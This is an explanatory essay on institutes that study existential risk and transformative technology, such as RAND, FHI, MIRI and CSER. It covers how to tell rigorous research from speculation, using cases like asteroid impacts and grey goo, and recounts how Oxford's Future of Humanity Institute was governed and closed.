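# Institutes that study transformative technology and existential risk: how to judge whether their work is research or speculation

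## What these institutes are and what rigour would mean

Since the middle of the twentieth century, and especially since 2000, researchers and donors have set up institutes to study transformative technology and existential risk. A transformative technology is one that people expect to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did; advanced AI is the usual example. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Some of these institutes are part of universities, while others are think tanks, which do research to influence policy.

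Critics call much of the institutes' work speculation. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, report this complaint about work on extreme risks from AI. They add that some of the concerns may only be confirmed in the future, so researchers get little useful feedback now. Defenders reply that someone has to start the work and that ordinary academic funding goes elsewhere. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, writes that academic funders like prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home, and that his own institute at Oxford began with none of these.

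### From RAND to the forecasting groups

According to RAND's *Our History*, the US Army Air Forces created Project RAND in 1946, under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, to keep the civilian mathematicians and engineers who had just helped win the war. It became an independent nonprofit in 1948. Its staff worked on nuclear deterrence and early computing, and some developed methods for studying the future. RAND researchers Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer introduced the Delphi technique with a study in 1964. The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?* reports that the study drew together the conclusions of more than 100 experts on subjects such as space exploration and weapons. Delphi is an ancestor of expert elicitation, the practice of asking specialists for probabilities using a set procedure.

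Herman Kahn had already left RAND by then. He founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 with Max Singer and Oscar Ruebhausen. He also wrote *The Year 2000*, a book of extrapolations, with Anthony Wiener. Hudson moved into domestic and economic questions when military research money shrank, according to its *History & Values*. Gordon and Helmer founded the Institute for the Future (IFTF) in 1968 with Paul Baran, whose RAND work on communications that could survive a nuclear attack contributed to the internet. IFTF started with support from the Ford Foundation.

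The Club of Rome dates from the same year but did not grow out of RAND. In April 1968 Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrialist, gathered 36 economists, scientists and officials in Rome, and the meeting broke down in arguments over technicalities and words. According to the Club's *A seed planted for the planet* (2026), the Club came out of a conversation afterwards at Peccei's home, where a small group including the British scientist Alexander King settled on the name. It commissioned *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which used a computer model of world population, industry, pollution, food and resources.

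Institutes devoted to a technology nobody had yet built came later. Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler founded the Foresight Institute in 1986; its *About* page describes Drexler as a founding father of nanotechnology. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had concluded that such a system might not share human values, and the institute turned to that problem. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

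The university centres followed. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) ran at Oxford from 2005 until April 2024, when a short statement replaced its website (Ough, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*). At Cambridge, the astronomer Martin Rees, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price launched the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012, though its first postdoctoral researchers started only in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*. Tallinn was also one of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. FLI is an independent nonprofit that makes grants, campaigns and holds conferences. It began in May 2014, and CSER helped to organise its first big AI conference, in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Because these institutes share people and events, agreement between two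 of them is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected institutes.

The groups of the 2020s have narrower jobs. ARC Evals, now called METR, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It began inside the Alignment Research Center and later became a separate nonprofit. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose core team includes the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger, was recruiting by December 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament it ran from June to October 2022, which brought together specialists in the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy on short-range questions.

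### Three waves of existential risk studies

The institutes define their subject differently. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, sort the field's history up to 2020 into three waves, each with its own definitions, values and methods. They place themselves in the latest wave, so their criticisms of the earlier two come from supporters of a rival approach. They also warn that the waves overlap, that many scholars have moved between them, and that none has replaced another.

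The transhumanist wave starts with a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later founded FHI. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Bostrom combined it with a form of utilitarianism on which more happy lives make a better universe, and he defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition is broad enough to include what Bostrom calls "crunches", in which human life goes on but never develops into something posthuman. A reader who does not share the transhumanist hope may see no catastrophe there, so comparing two probabilities of "existential risk" requires knowing which outcomes each author counts. Global catastrophic risk is a broader term for a risk of very great harm worldwide,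 whether or not humanity recovers. One definition that Beard and Torres quote sets the threshold at the deaths of roughly a tenth of the world's population, or comparable damage.

Researchers in this wave traced causal chains from a single trigger, such as an asteroid or an engineered virus, to disaster. They also used arguments that need hardly any data. In the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie defended at length, each person reasons as if she were a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Suppose she is about the 100-billionth. If 200 billion people will ever live, her chance of being in that place was one in 200 billion; if 100 trillion will, it was one in 100 trillion. Her place therefore multiplies the odds of the shorter future against the longer one by 500, whatever odds she started with. Beard and Torres note that researchers in the field widely accept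 such arguments and that outsiders generally doubt them.

The next wave came with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It took shape after 2009 and focused first on global poverty. Many of its members moved on to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, because most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that about 500 trillion more people could live if humanity lasted another ten million years on Earth. Members ranked causes by how important, neglected and tractable they were, a method Beard and Torres trace to the Open Philanthropy Project. That grantmaker, funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has been called Coefficient Giving since late 2025.

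These researchers compared actions by expected value, which they calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. This requires a probability for every outcome, including events that have never happened and so have no reference class (a set of past cases from which to estimate a frequency). The effective altruists treated probabilities as degrees of belief, which a person can always supply, and got them from expert surveys, simple models or one author's best guess after reviewing the evidence. They also brought far more money into the field, but Beard and Torres suggest that scholars may have kept criticisms to themselves for fear of driving that money elsewhere.

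Beard and Torres's own systems wave drew in people from disaster studies, earth science and public policy. Its members doubt that a single trigger explains a catastrophe, and they separate the hazard from the vulnerability and the exposure. In a volcanic super-eruption, the hazard is the eruption, the vulnerability is a world food supply that can fail, and the exposure is the dimmed sunlight that connects the two. On this view, a fairly small shock could bring down a fragile civilisation. The philosopher and lawyer Karin Kuhlemann adds that the field has favoured "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to a discipline, over slow, messy ones such as soil loss. The systems wave's breadth makes it less precise. Beard and Torres concede that its definitions are looser, and they describe one of its founding frameworks, by Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh, as underdeveloped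 and only informally applied.

### Speculation and rigour

The work in all three waves is speculative, if that means it makes claims about what may happen that no observation or test yet directly supports. Whether a claim is speculative depends on the evidence for it, whereas rigour is the degree to which people state the claim's premises and reasoning, open them to outside checking, test the claim in ways that could prove it wrong, and correct it when it is wrong. A claim can therefore be handled with more or less rigour, however speculative it is.

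RAND's first report, from May 1946, was speculative but carefully derived. It argued that the United States could put a satellite into orbit, more than a decade before Sputnik, and that the acceleration and heat could stay within limits a human passenger would survive. Nobody had yet launched a satellite, but the report set out its argument in more than 200 pages of charts and equations that an engineer could have checked for mistakes at the time. RAND naturally gives prominence to a report that came true, but the later success doesn't prove the work was rigorous, since a wild guess can also come true. RAND also had an advantage that most people who study existential risk lack, because the physics of rockets and orbits was already well understood.

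A claim can be empirical rather than speculative and still be careless, as some histories of these institutes show. Campos and Schiff date the founding of FHI to 2003, but Sandberg, writing from inside the institute, gives 2005. (The Oxford centre that shared offices with FHI dates from 2003, which may explain the error.) Beard and Torres have the right date for FHI but put MIRI's founding in 2005. MIRI's own timeline gives 2000, as do Campos and Schiff. Anyone could have checked these dates in a few minutes, but apparently nobody did. The errors do little damage to either chapter's argument.

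By this definition, researchers are rigorous if they state their premises, let outsiders check their work, make claims that could be shown wrong, and correct their errors. A reader can look for these practices by asking who controls and funds the institute, who reviews its papers, how its researchers arrive at their probabilities, and how its forecasts turned out.

Stated premises let a stranger redo the work. Bostrom once supposed that the future could hold 10^54 years of subjective life, gave that estimate a 1% chance of being right, and concluded that even a minute cut in existential risk, a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point (10^−20), would be worth as much as 10^20 human lives. On the premises as Beard and Torres report them, the sum is

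10^54 × 10^−2 × 10^−20 = 10^32 years of life,

or 10^30 lives of a century each, ten billion times the figure he gave. The discrepancy does his conclusion no harm, since the larger number would only strengthen it. Beard and Torres complain that effective altruists tend to repeat such claims uncritically, and then print this one without remarking on the arithmetic. The 10^54 itself remains as speculative as before.

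Outside checking usually means peer review, in which independent specialists examine a manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it. Many institutes also publish their own working papers, either before peer review or without it. The Future of Life Institute's *Our history* describes its 2015 grants as the world's first peer-reviewed programme for keeping AI safe and beneficial, but reviewers of a grant programme judge proposals, so the findings still need checking. Outsiders may also check work without being asked. When economists and scientists attacked *The Limits to Growth* as alarmist, they could point to a specific factor it had overlooked, innovation.

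Exposure to failure is the hardest mark of rigour for this field to meet. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a domain with extreme stakes, slow feedback on accuracy and few good stand-ins for long-run outcomes. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. In 2003 Rees put the chance that civilisation would survive the next hundred years at perhaps 50%. Nobody can score that forecast until about 2100, and even then it will score 0.25 whatever happens. *The Limits to Growth* forecast that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if present trends continued unchanged, so the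 forecast cannot be shown wrong if those trends change.

Corrections are easier to find, though they are often partial. Yudkowsky has disavowed everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier, including work from when he wanted to hasten the machines he now fears. MIRI openly says that it failed to prevent the danger from such machines, but it asserts that danger more firmly than ever, with human extinction as the default outcome.

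## Deciding when speculation counts as research

No experiment can test human extinction, so a reader who insists on experimental evidence must reject everything these institutes publish about it, however careful. Asking for no evidence at all would mean accepting even the careless work. Before checking the calculations or the funding, it helps to settle what kind of support a question allows. Philosophers argued about this in the 2000s, mostly over nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and human enhancement (the use of technology to extend people's bodies, minds or lifespans).

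### Nordmann's objection

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, attacked what he called speculative ethics. He had no quarrel with debates about glasses, Viagra or cosmetic surgery, whose effects people can already get. He objected to debates about immortality, new senses and links between minds and machines, which would all need breakthroughs that looked "theoretically possible at best". His argument has four premises:

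1. Authors open with "if this technology came" and then treat its consequences as a problem that demands attention now. The "if" disappears along the way.
2. Once it has gone, nobody checks whether present science is heading towards the technology at all.
3. People have only so much ethical attention to give, and whatever they spend on incredible futures they take away from present problems.
4. People cannot coherently imagine themselves as something other than what they are, so they have no standpoint from which to judge a radically enhanced humanity.

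He concludes that ethicists should start from the present and ask how credible a promised technology is, what acknowledged problem it would solve, and why anyone should accept it.

Life extension is Nordmann's clearest example of the vanishing "if". If people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Nordmann accepts this, but he rejects the further claim that anyone who doubts the research, however remote its chances of success, is complicit in murder.

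Nordmann also quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. The devices transmitted 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute four years later. According to the minutes, they might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann replies that no existing trend leads from steering a device by concentration to transmitting thoughts.

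The arithmetic is doubtful too. Forty bits is about five letters, so speech at 150 words a minute needs roughly 6,000 bits. If the speed had kept growing twentyfold every four years, by 2020 it would have reached

40 × 20^3.5 ≈ 1.4 million bits a minute.

If the rate had kept rising by 9.5 bits a minute each year, it would have reached 173 bits a minute, about one thirty-fifth of the rate of speech. Exponential growth would have taken it to more than 200 times the rate of speech. The goal may have been sensible, but its date did not come from the trend.

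Nordmann is less fair to Bostrom. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann reads this as inferring equal probability from uncertainty, and compares it with creationists' demand for equal treatment in schools. But Bostrom asked readers to consider a possibility, and the quoted passage doesn't put the odds at one half. Sandberg notes that progress in AI since then has surprised even people in the field. Anyone who had dismissed what Nordmann found incredible in 2007 would have dismissed advanced AI along with immortality.

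Nordmann does allow some thinking about the future. His model is the response to global warming. People first made sure the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it, rather than starting with an ethics for life under water. He also accepts invented scenarios as thought experiments, provided nobody believes them.

### What survives the replies

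Rebecca Roache, a philosopher at FHI, replied in 2008 and addressed the premise about scarce attention. She set aside the worries about inflated probabilities and unintelligible questions because she thought they made no compelling case against speculation by themselves. She argued that banning speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. She called the issue of speculation a red herring and said people should work on whatever does most to promote what is valuable. If an outcome is bad enough, ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports preparing for it even when very unlikely.

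Roache is right that scarcity alone does not favour the present. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a million deaths comes to 10,000 expected deaths, ten times as many as a certain loss of 1,000. But this calculation requires a defensible estimate of the one-in-a-hundred chance. An author who drops the "if" treats the event as nearly certain, and the calculation then justifies far too much attention to it. Roache's reply therefore weakens the premise about attention but makes the premise about the vanishing "if" more important. Nobody in this exchange measured whether work on distant futures draws people away from present problems.

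FHI had a stake in the answer, because its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of human enhancement, the subject Nordmann was attacking. According to Sandberg, the staff produced the reports the funder required and tried to protect some time for the questions they really cared about. The EU's funding of such a speculative subject complicates the usual complaint that public funders avoid speculation. FHI wound down the enhancement work from about 2010, because its likely impact over the coming years looked minor compared with that of global catastrophic risks and AI. The institute thus ended up close to Nordmann's view of how much priority enhancement deserved, although it moved its effort to a subject he had found just as incredible.

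Other writers sort speculative work by its purpose. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, a paper on speculative ethics, accepts extreme examples in basic moral philosophy if the principles being tested are supposed to hold in extreme circumstances. It finds unrealistic scenarios harder to justify in applied ethics, where they can divert attention from urgent issues. Grunwald accepts speculation about future technologies as long as its authors make clear what kind of knowledge they are offering, but he denies that it is applied ethics. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School, which gave FHI its first funding, argues that the more an author has to guess at a technology's features, the more theoretical the inquiry should remain.

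A workable rule for judging a publication is that speculation can support conclusions about ideas but not practical recommendations. A paper about an imaginary technology can show that a moral principle breaks down. It can also, as *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues, raise questions that nobody would otherwise have asked. It cannot show which technology a government should ban this year. The one exception to the rule is that a merely possible danger can justify a recommendation to find out more.

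The premise about imagining ourselves otherwise is a weaker objection to most work on existential risk, because people can see that extinction would be bad without knowing what it would be like to be posthuman. It does apply to treating Bostrom's "crunches" as catastrophes. In a crunch, humanity survives but never becomes posthuman, so an author would have to know that posthuman life would have been better.

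### Why scientists leave such questions alone

Speculative questions may be legitimate, but few university departments take them up. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, Currie attributes this to incentives. He distinguishes cold searches, which try solutions close to what researchers already expect, from hot searches, which jump to distant ones. For example, most people continue the series 1, 3, 5, 7 with 9, which is a cold search. Other rules also fit those numbers, and a hotter search would try them.

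Philosophers model the choice with a gambling machine that has two levers, each with an unknown chance of paying out. Suppose one lever pays 50% of the time and the other 60%. A player who tries each once will see the worse lever pay and the better one fail in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of cases. If she then plays only the lever that paid, she never discovers her mistake. A player who keeps trying both levers gives up some winnings but is less likely to settle on the worse one.

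Currie argues that modern science pushes researchers to settle early. Their peers decide who gets funded, and funders want the goals stated in advance. The head of a large laboratory who pursues a strange idea also risks the careers of everyone working there. Only three or four in every hundred British PhD students will get a permanent university post, according to a 2017 *Nature* editorial that Currie cites, so few can take that kind of risk. He borrows the term "reputation trap" from Huw Price, a co-founder of CSER, for subjects that can damage a scientist's reputation if she even considers them with an open mind.

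Currie concedes that this caution may do no harm in many subjects. He thinks existential risk is different because the events have no precedent, the systems involved are interconnected, and researchers don't know which dangers they have failed to think of. He likens the field to palaeontology, where scientists with little evidence make more progress by proposing bold scenarios and combining many methods.

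Currie had colleagues at CSER when he wrote this, so he too was defending his own kind of work. His argument is informal, and he calls his list of causes speculative. Still, it undermines the common inference that a subject is empty because scientists are silent about it. If they would avoid the subject either way, their silence is weak evidence. The argument gives no reason to believe any particular result, and Currie admits that his account does not obviously distinguish a creative search from a chaotic one.

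His definitions also give a reason to doubt the institutes. He measures a community's creativity by how widely its members search as a group, and daring people who share assumptions may all search in the same place. Closely connected institutes could settle early on one lever, as a university department does.

FHI defended itself in a similar way. Sandberg praises the courage to invest in "pre-paradigmatic" topics, which have no settled methods or discipline yet. The institute tried to find such topics, show that progress was possible, and hand them on. By 2016 its website said that a question had to be critically important for humanity's future, be unduly neglected, and be one that the staff had some idea how to answer or at least gain a useful insight into. Almost any imagined catastrophe can be called important and neglected, so the third condition is the main filter.

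Sandberg argues that the approach worked, pointing out that people once sneered at many of FHI's topics and later came to respect them. This is weak evidence, because FHI campaigned for those topics and mistaken ideas can become respectable too. FHI's decision to drop enhancement is better evidence that it chose between questions.

### How asteroid impact became a measured risk

In 1932 astronomers found the first asteroid known to cross the Earth's orbit. In 1941 Fletcher Watson of Harvard wrote about the danger of one a few miles wide hitting the planet. *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman 1998) lists similar remarks by Ralph Baldwin in 1949 and Ernst Öpik in 1957. Little came of them. In the late 1960s a class at MIT worked out what to do if the asteroid Icarus were on course to hit the Earth, but according to Chapman that study also "led nowhere". The first major search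 for such objects began in 1973, according to a notice of a NASA history of the subject in The Space Review (2022).

Nordmann's main complaint would not have applied to Watson's warning, which needed no new technology. But the warning would have failed Nordmann's positive test. He suggests that people can recognise a reasonable extrapolation by, for example, seeing that it is the basis for research that somebody is currently funding. Nobody was paying for a search in 1941. Funding reflects what funders believe, and in this case they were decades behind the astronomers.

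The study of impacts changed when scientists found a way to measure how often they happen. Eugene Shoemaker and others settled a long dispute by showing that impacts had formed Meteor Crater in Arizona and other craters that some geologists had attributed to volcanoes. Apollo astronauts brought back Moon rocks that laboratories could date. Scientists can work out how often objects of a given size have struck the Moon and its neighbour, the Earth, by counting the craters on a lunar surface of known age. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues published evidence, from a layer of iridium in Italian rock, that an asteroid about six miles wide had killed the dinosaurs. Chapman knows of no sign that their work prompted the NASA study that began the same summer, so the two groups seem to have recognised the danger independently.

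NASA then sponsored a workshop at Snowmass, Colorado, in July 1981. Chapman and Morrison report in *Risk to Civilization* that some participants put the chance of an impact destroying civilisation at about 1 in 100,000 a year, but thought it might be as high as 1 in 3,000 or as low as 1 in 10 million. The workshop never published its report, so for some years outsiders could not check the reasoning. But the participants had broken the question into parts that astronomers could work on, mainly how many large objects there were and what an impact would do.

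By 1992 estimates of the number of objects were much firmer. *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts*, a chapter in a NASA working group's report, describes estimates of how many were large enough to pose a global hazard as reliable to within a factor of two. It puts the chance of a strike that could destroy crops worldwide, and possibly end civilisation, at very roughly 1 in 10,000 during a lifetime. The Snowmass figure had been about 1 in 2,000. The environmental effects remained much less certain, because nobody had observed a large impact on Earth. The working group proposed a network of telescopes that could find nearly all the large asteroids in about 25 years instead of several centuries.

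An asteroid survey constantly produces negative results. Each asteroid found to miss the Earth is one fewer unknown threat, so the estimated danger falls as the search goes on. In 1998, Chapman expected that within two decades astronomers would be able to predict 75% of the risk exactly.

In March 1998, astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid, 1997 XF11, had a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2028, and newspapers around the world put it on their front pages. Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory then analyzed the orbit more fully using the available observations. According to EarthSky, they concluded that the Earth had never been in danger. The correction came out a day after the announcement. The announcement was careless, but it specified an object and a date, and other people had the data to refute it.

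Officials were slow to act on the measurements. In 1998 Chapman still found minimal funding for the work and little interest from the US emergency agency, FEMA. Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg date NASA's formal responsibility for planetary defence to 2016 in *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*. Official neglect can continue after good evidence exists, so it does not show that the evidence is weak.

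### Grey goo

Eric Drexler, who co-founded the Foresight Institute, warned of a different danger in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Tiny machines that could build copies of themselves from ordinary matter might escape control and consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". The argument relies on repeated doubling. Suppose one machine copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and every copy does the same. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be 2^36, or about 69 billion, machines. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes a machine that nobody knew how to build and a supply of energy and materials that never runs short.

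In 2004 Drexler himself played down the danger. He and Chris Phoenix argued that factories assembling products atom by atom would not need free-roaming machines that copied themselves, so the technology was unlikely to cause an accidental runaway. Someone might still build such machines on purpose.

Drexler deserves credit for revising his most famous warning, since many people never revise theirs. But no experiment had prompted the change. He had rethought the design of a technology that did not exist, and he did not question whether it would eventually arrive. Outsiders could dispute either version of the design, but they had no machine to test.

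Nordmann's distinction between physical and technical possibility applies here. A thing is physically possible if it breaks no law of nature, and technically possible if people can build it. Drexler's method, which Sandberg calls exploratory engineering, tries to put limits on what unbuilt technologies could do. Such work can be careful, and it can show that a device is physically possible, but it doesn't show that anyone will manage to build one. In 2024, Sandberg still described the potential of atomically precise manufacturing as "as-yet unrealized", but suggested that advances in protein engineering and AI might make the field matter sooner than many expect. That suggestion has no deadline, so no number of years without progress could prove it wrong.

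Nanotechnology also produced a risk that scientists could test. Nordmann mentions the toxicity of nanoparticles, which started a new discussion about how to govern risk. The particles already existed, so a laboratory could study their effects and report that a given kind did no harm. Nanoparticle toxicity is a better comparison with grey goo than asteroids are, because both worries came out of the same field at about the same time. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* draws a similar contrast between bioethics, whose founders in the 1960s took up problems in long-established medical practice, and nanoethics, whose founders had much less to study.

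Three things separated the asteroid and nanoparticle risks from grey goo. The mechanism was already at work in the world, scientists could measure some part of the risk with existing tools, and someone could report that the danger was absent or smaller than feared. These conditions are easier to see in hindsight. Watson had a mechanism in 1941, but nobody had a decent estimate for another forty years. A danger that fails these conditions may still be real, and nobody has shown that grey goo is impossible. The conditions determine how much a reader can ask of an institute. When all three hold, it should offer estimates with stated error ranges and data that others can use. When none holds, it can still reason carefully about possibilities, but any probabilities it gives are opinions.

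A question can also become testable over time. When Nordmann wrote, nobody had anything resembling human-level AI to examine. Researchers can now use tests such as METR's to check claims about what existing systems can do. Claims about how a far more capable system would behave still depend partly on argument.

### Questions to ask before going further

- Has anyone observed the mechanism, or does the harm depend on something nobody has built? If it depends on an invention, the authors should list the steps still missing and say whether current research is working on them.
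- What could someone measure now that would raise or lower the estimate? It may be only a part of the risk, as the number of large asteroids was.
- Who could report that the danger is smaller than claimed? That person needs access to the data, and ideally should not be the one who raised the alarm.
- Is the "if" still there in the conclusion? Try giving the technology a one-in-a-hundred chance of arriving, and see whether the recommendations still make sense.
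- What does the publication want people to do? Watson's warning was enough to justify looking for asteroids. In 1998, with far better evidence, Chapman still thought it was not worth keeping defences ready on a launch pad.

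## Finding out who founded an institute and who controls it

An institute can correct its own alarms only if somebody there is free to report that a danger is smaller than colleagues have claimed. That freedom depends partly on who hired the person and who decides whether the person stays. Most of the facts are public, in the institute's own history, its staff pages and, if it is a charity, the official register. Five are worth looking up:

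- Who founded it, and which circles the founder moved in before. Founders tend to hire people they know, and they choose the first questions.
- Whether it has a host. A university centre has to follow the university's rules on hiring, pay and grants, while an independent institute answers mainly to its own board.
- Its legal form. A centre inside a university usually cannot sign contracts or accept money in its own right. An independent charity can do both, and it has named trustees.
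- Who hires the researchers and for how long, and whether anyone from outside sits on the appointment panel.
- Who can close it. This is often someone other than the director.

### The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford

FHI is a good case because its staff described its rise and end at length. Bostrom was already a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy when he heard that James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur, planned to fund research about the future. He took his case to the university's development office, according to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025). In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, the largest gift the university had ever received, and a small part of it funded FHI for three years.

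The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, so the university employed its staff and had to approve its grants. Bostrom hired three researchers. At first, outside faculty members sat on the appointment panels, and some of the people he hired had to produce work that other academics could follow. Sandberg, one of the three, remembers this as a constraint, but it did not slow them down much. He counts 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and chapters between November 2005 and July 2007, though he concedes that some of the research may have been done to satisfy grants.

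Bostrom tried to spare his staff the demands of academic life other than research. They did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in the usual academic ways. In return, they accepted insecure jobs. Sandberg writes that Oxford makes it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and let them run out when a researcher was not a good fit. It offered an extension to about 30% of the people it hired.

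Sandberg thinks this let FHI take chances on unusual people and keep those who loved the work, while careerists left. But it also gave whoever decided on extensions power over everyone still on a first contract. A researcher hoping to be among the three in ten has a reason not to tell the director that his best-known argument fails. Neither Sandberg nor Ough describes a case of this, and Sandberg lists intellectual honesty among the things FHI valued.

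Donors gave FHI much more after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors. Its largest team studied how governments and companies should manage AI. The Research Scholars Programme brought in young researchers for two years at a time. Sandberg admits that FHI needed more internal structure as it grew and "somewhat failed" to build it.

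By then most of the research team were not philosophers, although a philosophy faculty still administered them. Senior appointments were nearly impossible to arrange for anyone whose discipline belonged to another faculty. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Even small transactions were slow. After the funder and the university had approved one small grant, FHI's administrators had to read and write 308 emails to get it into the institute's account.

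In 2020 Oxford stopped FHI from hiring or raising money, with occasional negotiated exceptions. Most staff were on short contracts, so a hiring ban would gradually close the institute. By June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. FHI had also lost the ability to update its own website. Jan Kulveit, who had led a COVID-19 forecasting project there, was offered money to extend it worldwide, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, and the extension never happened.

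In January 2023 the university suspended Bostrom while it investigated an old email, discussed below. He could not contact his colleagues until August. Staff told Ough that when they asked about FHI's future, the university refused to speak to them because that was a matter for FHI's director. An institute that depends so heavily on one person has nobody to negotiate for it when that person is away. Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who wanted his computer back. FHI closed on 16 April.

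### What Oxford has left unexplained

Sandberg blames FHI's closure on "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Bostrom called it "death by bureaucracy" in a statement that the Oxford Times quotes. In the same report, a university spokesperson said that Oxford regularly considers the best structures for its research, had decided after such consideration to close FHI, and recognised FHI's important contribution to an emerging field. The philosophy site Daily Nous obtained a differently worded statement, which a commenter copied into the LessWrong thread *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*. In that version, the decision had been "difficult", but neither statement includes a reason for it.

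Bostrom says the university's private explanation was that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. Oxford has not contradicted him. The explanation fits Sandberg's passing remark that much of FHI's biggest grant went unspent because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and then imposed the freeze. It is less clear why such a well-funded institute could not have paid for more administrators.

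FHI was also partly to blame, as some of its own staff have admitted. Sandberg writes that it put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough heard that FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the bill. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but said it set the institute back administratively by about a year.

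Ough's reporting is the fullest by an outsider, but it draws mostly on FHI's side of the quarrel. The faculty's chair declined to comment, and the university answered Ough's detailed questions with its standard statement. Ough had admired the institute since visiting it as a young reporter, and the magazine that ran his shorter article discloses that it receives money from FHI's largest donor. Even so, he reports plenty that reflects badly on FHI.

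The email cannot have caused the freeze, though this is a popular explanation, because it became public in January 2023, more than two years after the freeze began. A commenter in *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalls being consulted in a review of FHI's position at Oxford before the email came out, when relations were already "highly dysfunctional". FHI may still have had fewer allies because of the email when the faculty decided about the contracts. Bostrom asked whether the email had played a part, and says the university told him it had not.

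The reasons for the freeze remain unknown. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, published by Daily Nous, notes that the faculty had never made them public and that they might have concerned staff, administration, money or the research. Sandberg attributes the freeze to the faculty and Ough attributes it to the university, so it is also unclear who imposed it. One LessWrong commenter had heard gossip that FHI annoyed Oxford by hiring many junior people, but another called that account misleading. FHI's senior staff held talks about moving to the Faculty of Physics and suspect that the philosophers sabotaged the plan, but they have offered no public evidence.

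Oxford has not indicated whether it thought FHI's research was poor. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it", but that is one person's impression. Within four months of the closure, the university announced a new AI laboratory in the same faculty, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI, so the subject alone was evidently not the obstacle. Readers therefore cannot treat the closure as a judgment that FHI's work was good or bad.

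### Four other arrangements

Cambridge has kept CSER, which Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to set up in 2012 while he was FHI's administrator. He became its founding executive director. Since November 2023 CSER has been one of three centres in the Institute for Technology and Humanity, alongside the Centre for Human-Inspired AI and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The institute has its own director, Stephen Cave. CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023) reports that the university's vice-chancellor praised the new institute at its launch as a sign that Cambridge was rising to the challenge of new technology. FHI had no such public support from the head of its university in its last years.

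CSER now also teaches a master's degree. Teaching takes time away from research, but it brings in students and fees and gives a university a familiar reason to keep a centre open. It also exposes staff each year to newcomers who have not yet accepted the field's assumptions. Bostrom complained to Ough that Oxford's philosophers judged hires by who would teach ancient philosophy for the next forty years. An institute that did no teaching had little to offer people with that priority.

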